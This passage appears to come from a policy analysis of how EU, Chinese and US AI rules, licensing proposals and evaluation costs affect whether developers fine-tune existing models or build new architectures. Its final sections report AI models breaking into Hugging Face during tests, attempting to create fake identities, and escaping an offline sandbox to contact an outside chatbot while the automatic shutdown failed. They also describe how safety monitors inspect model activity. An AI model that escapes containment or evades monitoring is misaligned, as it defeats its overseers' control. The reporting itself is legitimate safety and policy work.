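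As a result, the same fine-tune can have different consequences depending on who does it. If the original developer uses 3×10^23 FLOP to make its model better at hacking, it must reassess the model first. An outside company that does the same to a downloaded copy isn't the provider and has no such duty.

### A discount for "similarly safe" models

The safety chapter also reduces some duties for a model that resembles one already considered safe. Its second appendix begins by defining the model used for comparison, the safe reference model, which plays a role like that of a predicate for a medical device. It must meet three conditions:

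- Either it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its developer found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The company making the comparison knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- Nothing else gives good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models to use them for comparison. To use another developer's model, it needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the parameters. In practice, this limits the comparison to the developer's own models and some well-documented open ones. The first condition allows comparison with older models that never went through the Code's assessment.

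The developer then has to show that its new model is similarly safe or safer, which also requires meeting three conditions. First, the developer must look for risks and find no materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that harm. The developer can ignore measurement error and minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and no other reason to think it is greater.

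The developer applies these conditions separately to each risk. Every signatory to the Code must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model might meet the conditions for weapons but not for cyberattacks.

| Duty | What happens if the model qualifies |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outside experts | Not required for that risk |
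| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for that risk |
| An updated Model Report every six months for the most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | Not required |
| Publishing a summary of the company's safety framework | Not required if all its models qualify |

The company still has to identify and analyse risks, run its own evaluations, put safeguards in place, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report, which must justify the comparison. So the discount mostly removes outside scrutiny. (A separate exemption from the Code's security measures applies to any model less capable than one whose parameters anybody can download.)

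If a reference model turns out not to be safe, companies that relied on it have six months to find another or complete all the parts of the assessment they skipped. This is stricter than the FDA's treatment of recalled predicates. The Code also seems to prevent long chains of comparisons, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped parts of it arguably hasn't. But the chapter doesn't say this explicitly, and small increases in capability could still add up if the AI Office interpreted this requirement more loosely.

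These conditions don't require the two models to share an architecture or a base model. A small model with an entirely new design could qualify if it was no more capable than the reference model and behaved no more dangerously. But fine-tuning the reference model itself for security work could produce a model that doesn't qualify, because it scored higher on hacking tests. Since the scores can't be materially higher, a company can't use the discount for its most capable model yet, whether it modified an old model or built a new one. The discount mainly helps with cheaper and smaller models released after a flagship model.

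### How architecture still matters

Although the conditions don't mention novelty, a new architecture can make them harder to meet. A developer has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and people usually know less about an unfamiliar design. Suppose a reference model scores 60 on a hacking test. A fine-tune scores 58, and the developer is confident that its true ability is within 1 point of that. A model with a new architecture scores only 56, but nobody has much experience of getting the best performance out of such a design, so its true ability might be 6 points higher. The plausible maximum is 59 for the fine-tune and 62 for the new model. Only the fine-tune clearly qualifies, even though the new model scored lower. (All these numbers are invented.)

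Developers can also benefit from studying a new design less, because the third condition concerns "known" differences and they will know of fewer. The required safety margin should prevent this, but developers choose the margin themselves before the AI Office sees the report.

Architecture also affects what evaluators can observe. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators check it for signs of deception or awareness of being tested. A design that did more of its reasoning in internal numbers would remove some of that evidence. Evaluators could then have much better grounds for trusting one of two models with identical scores. Under the Code, developers should tell the AI Office if a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read, and should summarise any new architecture that substantially improves capabilities or efficiency. These reporting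 duties add little to the cost of a new design unless the information leads the AI Office to ask for more.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and evaluation results. The lighter requirements for similarly safe models would need such checks more than most of the Code, because a developer that uses them also avoids the outside evaluators who might have noticed a mistake.

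Developers may also find it harder to find evaluators for a new design. The Code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but the developer must then account for the missing evidence when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This could leave the least familiar models with the least outside testing, or make their developers wait.

### What happens if only the fine-tuner has duties

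The one-third rule leaves most duties with the maker of the original model. Some companies would instead prefer rules for particular uses of AI, such as medicine, and none for the underlying general model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how that arrangement could make products less safe.

In their model, one company, the generalist, builds a general-purpose AI model, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use. Before work starts, the two bargain over how to share the revenue. The generalist then chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, and the specialist builds on the result. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

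A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the result arises. It leaves out performance and splits revenue equally. Each unit of safety in the final product earns 4 in revenue, so each company gets 2. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so one unit costs 1 and two units cost 4.

| Rule | Safety of the general model | Safety of the final product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
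|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Final product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| General model must reach 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.40 |
| General model must reach 1.2 and final product 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Without rules, each company adds one unit of safety, because adding more would cost it more than it would earn in return. In the second row, the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 1.8, slightly less than it was already delivering. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 regardless, so it adds nothing and keeps its share of the revenue. The specialist does all the work and stops at the minimum, so the rule reduces safety from 2.0 to 1.8.

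The paper's other main finding is that a stricter rule on both companies makes the product safer and leaves both better off than with no rule. Each company would have been willing to invest more if it were sure the other would too, and the rule provides that assurance.

The finding that a rule can backfire depends on several assumptions. Customers must be willing to pay more for safer products, because otherwise neither company would invest in safety without a rule. The specialist must be able to make up for safety that the generalist leaves out, which may be unrealistic if a fault lies deep in the base model. Both companies must know each other's costs, and the regulator must be able to measure safety and reliably punish violations. The last assumption fits the AI Act poorly because evaluation methods are so new. The simplified version also exaggerates the specialist's loss by fixing the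 revenue split, whereas in the paper's model the specialist could bargain for a larger share in advance.

If the assumptions roughly hold, they support the EU's decision to regulate the makers of large general models directly. The EU also plans duties for companies that sell AI systems for high-risk uses, but it has postponed that part of the Act. Those rules have their own test of "substantial modification", which the think tank report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) applies to cases such as software that evaluates job candidates. Until the rules take effect, the EU is closest to the third row of the table, with requirements for the general model and few for the company that adapts it. However, the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model can't train its own system from scratch, so we can't use their results to estimate how many companies will fine-tune instead because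 of the one-third rule.

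## AI licensing in China and in American proposals

The EU lets a developer release a general-purpose model without asking permission. In China, a company that offers a chatbot or other generative AI service to the public has to file it through the local internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains. In practice, officials test the service and decide whether to list it, so filing works much like licensing.

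No American law yet requires approval before release. Three states have passed laws that mostly require developers to publish information, and members of Congress have proposed stricter rules.

### What a Chinese company has to pass

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI regulation, traces the duty to file to internet rules from 2022, which first required providers of influential recommendation algorithms to register those algorithms and assess their security. Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023. These cover services for the public in China, so a laboratory can experiment with new designs without filing.

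A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, set out what the security assessment should contain. A national standard replaced it in November 2025 with the same general approach. The 2024 version included these tests:

- People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to 90%.
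- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should.

Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as politically forbidden statements, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The pass marks are the same for every architecture, and a company with an entirely new design would face the same questions as one with a fine-tuned model.

Developers who know the pass marks still face some uncertainty, because officials also ask their own questions. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company failed its first attempt, wasn't clearly told why, asked its peers what to change, and passed the second time after a process that took months. In Beijing, the average filing time has fallen from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), which credits one-on-one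 guidance from the city's regulator.

Even a two-month wait can matter for a product with a short life. In the earlier example, the fine-tune had a return of 2.0 and the new architecture 1.5. Suppose a better product replaces the fine-tune after six months and the new architecture after two years. With a two-month wait, the fine-tune loses a third of its value and the new architecture loses a twelfth, so their returns fall to 1.33 and 1.38. The wait slightly favours the more ambitious project, as long as both have to wait.

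### The lighter route for applications

An application that directly uses a model that has already been through filing can avoid the full process, and its maker only has to register it with a local office. The application must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

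The notice limits registration to applications that call a filed model directly. A company that downloads an open model and trains it further has changed the model, so it presumably needs a full filing. China therefore regulates modifying a model more strictly than using one, whereas the EU's one-third rule exempts most companies that modify a model from provider duties. The Chinese system gives a company a reason to build software around someone else's model, but much less reason to fine-tune an existing model instead of developing a new architecture.

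Developers who have already filed seem to have more freedom. In September and October 2026 the regulator listed 133 newly filed services and only one change to an existing filing, although developers must have updated many filed models in that time. Most updates evidently don't lead to a published change.

The next table shows how many services took each route. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the first row is MLex's totals minus those figures. The early 2026 counts combine two entries from Digital Policy Alert. The summer counts come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

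| Period | Full filings | Registrations | Registrations as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 26% |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 43% |
| January–April 2026 | 120 | 95 | 44% |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 36% |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 52% |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 63% |
| Total | 1,245 | 955 | 43% |

The growing share of registrations is weak evidence that the rules steer companies away from building their own models. If companies were doing this to avoid the full process, filings should have fallen as registrations rose, but filings also rose slightly. Most companies that want a chatbot for hotel guests would not have trained a model under any rules. Both routes also existed throughout 2026, so the difference between them can't by itself explain why registrations more than tripled between early summer and autumn. Cheaper models, better models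 or stricter enforcement against unregistered applications could all have contributed.

The counts show that a system of prior approval can handle many products. But the regulator counts a fine-tune of an open model the same way as a model trained from scratch, so it's unclear from the counts how many of the 1,245 filed services run on new designs.

### California, New York and a vetoed bill

The laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on the most advanced models center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

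California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. A developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers don't need a regulator to approve the report before they release the model.

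SB 53 requires the same report for a new model as for a substantially modified one, so developers have little reason under the law to prefer modification. Minor changes need no report, and each large company explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. Counting fewer changes as substantial would save a company some paperwork, but hardly enough to affect which model it builds. The law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations may matter more. DeepSeek's V3 used about a 27th of that amount, so a developer with a similarly efficient design could release a very capable model without any duties under SB 53.

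New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, which would have closed a gap that the EU leaves open. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the Act close to SB 53, including its treatment of new and substantially modified models.

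An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with modified models in much more detail. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. If another company fine-tuned such a model with less than 3×10^25 operations, the result was a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the original nor its derivatives caused critical harm. If the other company used at least that much compute and spent more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model, and that company became responsible for it.

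If one company had trained an open model with 2×10^26 operations and a second had fine-tuned it with 10^25 to write attack software, SB 1047 would have required the first company to anticipate that use before releasing the model. The base model's developer would therefore have borne compliance costs for other people's fine-tunes. This would have favoured fine-tuning as long as someone still released a base model, but it would also have given developers of large models a good reason not to let anyone download them.

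Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected to its threshold based on cost and scale because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, kept the compute threshold but dropped developers' responsibility for derivatives of their models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), they released a longer draft in June, days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. They introduced the act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

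The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as California and adds duties as the developer gets bigger.

| Developer of a frontier model | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Any amount | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows it |
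| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also have a licensed outside verifier judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

Under the bill, the government would license the verifiers rather than the models. Its only direct power over releases would be the Secretary of Commerce's authority to suspend the development or deployment of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill.

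A developer reaches a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A start-up that had spent $12 billion and earned $1 billion over three years would count as large but not very large, and one that had spent $3 billion and earned $20 million would have only the basic duties. Companies trying a new architecture often spend heavily for years before they sell much, so requiring both helps some of them. Established companies pay for the verifier whatever they build. The verifier assesses the company's framework, governance and safeguards, and much of that work shouldn't depend on how novel the next model is.

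Even if Congress wrote no preference for familiar models into the law, the licensing rules for verifiers could still make unfamiliar designs more expensive. A verifier would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if it had failed to point out inadequate safeguards in models it verified. Either could happen more easily with a new architecture, so a cautious verifier would ask for more evidence or charge more.

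The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed", such as adding a feature or releasing the parameters, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Releasing the parameters of an unchanged model would count. But if a developer trained its model further and made it much better at hacking, while offering it to customers in the same way, the definition might not apply unless officials treated the result as a new model. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more precise criteria.

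The bill also leaves unclear what duties an outside company has when it fine-tunes another developer's frontier model. The bill counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a small company downloads a model trained with 1.5×10^26 operations and adds 10^23. If the original compute counts, the small company has made a frontier model and must publish a report, while a company that trains a new model from scratch with 9×10^25 operations has no duties. If only the small company's own compute counts, neither company has duties. The first reading would favor training from scratch over fine-tuning, whereas the EU's rules favor fine-tuning.

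Under the bill, the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Officials would have to consider advances in efficiency when they review the threshold, but such advances usually reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. A new design that matched today's best models with 5×10^25 operations would not be covered until Congress changed the bill.

### A power to block releases

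In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would come closer to licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the talks. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would apply to the most capable models and override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing the extent of the blocking power.

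A model that needs a licence stays off the market until the government acts, so every developer waits, whereas a model subject to a blocking power can be released unless the government objects. The main burden on developers is then the chance of being blocked, which is likely to be higher for an unfamiliar model. If that chance were 2% for the fine-tune in the worked example and 20% for the new architecture, the fine-tune's return would fall from 2.0 to 1.96 and the new architecture's from 1.5 to 1.2. So a rarely used blocking power could steer developers towards familiar designs more strongly than a licence with a short, predictable wait.

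Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its effect on what developers build will depend on how the full bill defines its terms. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress had already proposed a federal reviewer, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, to oversee frontier models.

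*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes basing safeguards on a model's danger instead of on compute or revenue. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, much as they already classify nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards each level requires.

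The trigger determines which projects get reviewed. The table applies four possible triggers to invented projects. The compute column uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Project | Model not yet filed | Compute | Dangerous capability | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small company builds a travel app on a filed model | No | No | No | No |
| A small company fine-tunes a frontier model for hacking | Yes | Depends on whether the original compute counts | Yes | No |
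| A small company trains an efficient new design, as capable as the best models, with 5×10^25 operations | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A very large company trains a weak experimental design with 10^24 operations and releases it | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only the capability trigger covers the two dangerous projects and exempts the two harmless ones. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs a review. A developer can calculate its compute before training starts but may not know what an unfamiliar design can do until months later, and investors will have to price in that uncertainty. I still expect a capability trigger to cause less distortion than a filing rule that exempts only applications, provided the tests work equally well on old and new designs.

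### The case for an FDA for AI

Some people want the government to license frontier models the way the FDA licenses drugs. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They call it approval regulation, in which a company must do a minimum amount of experimentation and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results.

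One argument for licensing is that requiring approval produces knowledge. A company has little reason to pay for a rigorous test that might make its product unsellable. Until 1962, companies could sell drugs in the United States without proving that they worked. Congress then began requiring proof, and the FDA had outside scientists re-examine drugs it had approved on safety alone. By 1984 the agency had completed action on 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

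A numerical example shows the incentive. Suppose half of all new models are safe and worth 20 to buyers, while the other half are worth nothing to buyers and do 30 of damage to other people. Nobody can tell them apart without a test that costs 3.

| Policy | Developer's expected profit | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | −5 |
| Compulsory test that catches every unsafe model | 7 | 7 |
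| Compulsory test that catches half of them | At most 7 | −0.5 |
| Compulsory test that catches none | 7 | −8 |

Without a test, buyers pay the average value of 10. A developer that tests its model and publishes the result earns 20 half the time and nothing otherwise. That also averages 10, but the test costs 3, so the developer won't test voluntarily, even though a perfect test would be worth 12 to society. Making the developer liable for the damage would give it a reason to test, but courts may be unable to collect for a catastrophe. The power to refuse permission solves this because a developer that skips the test can't sell its model.

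Approval may also reassure buyers. A hospital that can't evaluate a model itself might buy one that a trusted agency has examined. Strict rules could therefore enlarge a market, and unfamiliar products would benefit most because they have no reputation to rely on.

The drug precedent also has a drawback. Sam Peltzman calculated in a 1973 paper that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Economists dispute how much of that fall the law caused.

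### A product that keeps changing

Carpenter and Ezell are sympathetic to approval regulation but doubt that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI. One of their objections is that the regulated product is hard to define. A drug sold in a pharmacy contains the same molecule that was tested in the trial, but a developer may change an AI model before a regulator finishes testing it, and customers can alter it further by connecting it to new tools.

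A licensing agency's effect on which AI systems developers build would depend almost entirely on how it handled changes to approved models. If each altered version needed full approval, developers would save up their changes and release them together, and cheap fine-tunes would be discouraged most. If the agency accepted a short supplement for changes, as the FDA does for approved devices, modifications would become cheap and most of the compliance cost would fall on new architectures. An "FDA for AI" could therefore encourage or discourage modifications, and people who argue about it without specifying how it would treat them are leaving out the part that matters here.

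They also point out that regulators face deep uncertainty about the harms. Designers of a cancer trial can count deaths and know roughly how many patients they need, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control. China has a settled test because its regulator mostly wants to know whether a model gives forbidden answers. A sample of 1,000 questions can measure that reasonably well but would reveal little about a rare and catastrophic failure.

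In the table above, testing is worth its cost only if it catches more than a fifth of unsafe models, so even an imperfect test can be better than none. However, a test's accuracy may vary between architectures. An agency that trusted its tests only for transformers would reasonably demand more from developers of other architectures, who would have to pay for research into the tests as well as the model. The first maker of a new kind of medical device bears a similar cost.

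Another objection to licensing AI models like drugs is that an unsafe drug mostly harms the people who take it, after it goes on sale, while an AI model can harm people who never use it, even before release, as with the agents that escaped from test environments in 2026. Approval at the point of sale would come too late to prevent harm before release, but approval before training would require judging a model that doesn't exist yet. Responsibility for an AI model is also spread among its developer, the companies that adapt it and those that run it, while a drug normally has one sponsor.

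Carpenter and Ezell conclude that governments should learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve the tests before relying on approval. The FRONTIER Act could help, because each verifier would have to submit its own benchmarks and methods to the government, and officials could later compare them with the incidents developers reported. Because the bill requires verification only for very large companies, most of the early evidence would come from the designs those companies already use.

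## What evaluation costs a frontier AI developer

Testing requirements can change what developers build only if testing costs enough to matter. No large developer appears to have published itemised costs for evaluating a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The estimates people usually quote are for AI applications with particular uses, such as medicine or hiring.

### Estimates for applications and small companies

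Marino and Lane repeat a figure of up to 17% of a system's total expense, which appears to come from a 2021 study that Andrea Renda and colleagues wrote for the European Commission. Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back* gives it as 17.6%. The study estimated the cost of the duties for high-risk applications, which the EU has since postponed. It can't have covered duties for general-purpose models, because the AI Act that the Commission proposed in 2021 had none.

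The article argues that small companies actually pay far more. It draws on its writers' experience with PerceptIn, a start-up that offered small self-driving vehicles to cities. Each PerceptIn project cost an average of $150,000 in research and development and $344,000 in compliance. For a pilot in a European city, the company had set aside 20 person-days and $10,000 to deal with regulators, but officials asked for a plan covering 40 risky situations, and the work took 400 person-days and $200,000. In China, where no testing standard existed, the company spent $300,000 a year designing its own tests.

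These are one company's figures for vehicles on public roads, and they include a marketing campaign meant to reassure Japanese officials, so we can't infer from them what it costs to evaluate a language model. But the company spent much of the money working out what regulators would accept, which also slows down the first medical device of its type.

In the article's simulation of rising compliance costs, tripling the fixed part cuts the start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7% but barely changes a technology giant's. A drop of 20 percentage points means that the fixed cost was originally 10% of the start-up's revenue. For a company with a hundred times the revenue and the same fixed cost, tripling it would cut the margin by only 0.2 points. The result therefore follows from assuming that the cost is the same for companies of any size. That assumption is fair for a standard form but poor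 for the heaviest duties on AI models, which apply mainly to the largest developers.

### What the largest developers spend

Accounting rules partly explain why nobody outside these companies knows the total. As Kennedy School Review points out, a company doesn't have to disclose compliance costs separately if they are too small to matter to investors, and the cost of engineers' time usually appears under research and development.

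Suppose a developer employs 100 people on evaluations, safeguards and reports at $500,000 each, spends $40 million on computing for tests, and pays outside testers $10 million. The total is $100 million a year. That equals 2% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year. The figures behind the $100 million total are invented, but they would have to be far too low for these costs to be large relative to budgets or revenues of this size.

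Keeping models under control while they train and take tests seems to cost more than the tests do. In August 2026 OpenAI described a new system that watches its models for attempts to steal data, break into other systems or defeat safeguards. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company won't pass this cost on to customers.

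If $2 billion of a $5 billion research budget went to monitored work (an invented share), the monitoring would cost $400 million, four times the testing bill above. Nuclear plants face a similar surcharge. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that quality requirements add 23% to the cost of their concrete and 41% to the cost of their steel.

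OpenAI's percentage surcharge applies unevenly, so it can change the ranking of projects, which a percentage surcharge normally doesn't. It covers evaluations with tools and reinforcement learning with tools. In reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, the developer rewards the model for successful attempts at a task. The surcharge therefore adds much more to the cost of continuing to improve an existing base model than to the cost of pre-training a new one.

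Anthropic's main published figure is the roughly 150 product engineers it moved to security work starting in April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). If each costs $500,000 a year, together they would cost $75 million a year, and the company also loses whatever they would have built.

Some of this spending is needed because evaluations have become dangerous. During an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Developers now have to build secure environments to test how well a model can attack computers.

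Developers must also allow for fines. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, an article from a Washington think tank that wants the Act simplified, Nagrath (2026) objects that the EU bases its maximum fines on a company's worldwide revenue. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide revenue, would be about $8.5 billion, or nearly two-thirds of the AI revenue. But if Microsoft saw a 1% chance of that fine, the expected cost would be about $85 million.

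### Four weeks out of a lead

The EU's Code of Practice gives 20 business days (four weeks) as an adequate period for most evaluations. Four weeks is less than 0.5% of a 17-year period of protected drug sales, but it can be a much larger share of the time in which a developer earns the most from an AI model.

An AI developer usually can't use a patent to stop a rival from training an equally good model with its own data and chips. It can charge more or win more customers only until a rival catches up, so its lead is comparable to a drug's exclusivity window. In the model of missing cancer drugs, the day a rival catches up would replace the day the patent expires. The table shows how much of a lead various delays use up. The lead lengths are illustrative.

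| Delay | 13-week lead | 26-week lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 12% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 4 weeks | 31% | 15% | 4% |
| 12 weeks | 92% | 46% | 12% |

The real loss can be greater, because a new model may take time to win customers. If sales start at 1 in the first week and rise by 1 every week, the developer earns 351 over a 26-week lead and 253 over a 22-week lead, so a four-week delay costs it 28% of the total. But the developer keeps selling its previous model during the delay, so it loses only the extra income from the new one.

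A delay that applies to every project, like the two-month wait for filing in China, hurts projects with short leads most. New architectures may not earn longer leads, though. If a developer publishes its design, as DeepSeek does, rivals may use it in their next models.

Delay also distorts the choice of projects less in AI than in medicine, where a drug keeps helping patients after its patent expires. Once a rival releases an equally good AI model, the first model no longer gives its users or its maker an advantage, so their losses are closer in size than in medicine.

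A lead also differs from a patent because it depends on what rivals do. If a rule delays every developer by four weeks, a company with a 26-week lead keeps all 26 weeks, though they start later, whereas waiting four weeks alone would cut its lead to 22. This helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of four AI companies asked the American government to help create a way of slowing development if necessary. Agreeing privately on a slowdown is risky. Altman and Amodei, who run the two companies, have both called for slower development, and their calls have already contributed to an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

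Testing need not delay a release by the full four weeks. A developer can run thousands of test questions at once by using more chips, whereas a drug trial has to last until patients get better or die. The developer can also start testing on checkpoints, the copies of a model that it saves during training. If 15 of the 20 days of testing can use a late checkpoint, testing delays the release by only one week, or 4% of a 26-week lead. But the last stages of training may give the model abilities that the checkpoint lacked, and extra chips don't speed up tests in which a human expert tries to misuse the model.

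### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its own work, though no law required it to. The pauses offer rare evidence of how a delay affects a frontier developer.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which could restart. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while it tried smaller ones. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

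GPT-6 Astra was the most affected model. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity ability in its safety rules, and many training and testing runs stopped until staff could move them to a more secure system. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that the model launched on 3 September. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also puts the time between pause and release at about a month. That is close to the Code's 20 business days, but outsiders don't know when OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra, so the true delay could have been shorter or longer.

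OpenAI may have lost less of its lead than the length of its pause suggests. In mid-August, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks.

The second pause began after 20 September, when an internal research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's safety case for the run had relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet. The company stopped that run, then all other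 training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, as Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. Frontier models now practise browsing on a stored copy of the web.

An 11-day pause can delay particular projects for much longer. OpenAI stopped training the model that had escaped and planned to start again with changes meant to make it better behaved. Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the company had withdrawn a planned release and that GPT-6.1 would probably be late. The OpenAI measurements that Raschka cites already include GPT-6.2 Astra, so the series recovered fairly quickly.

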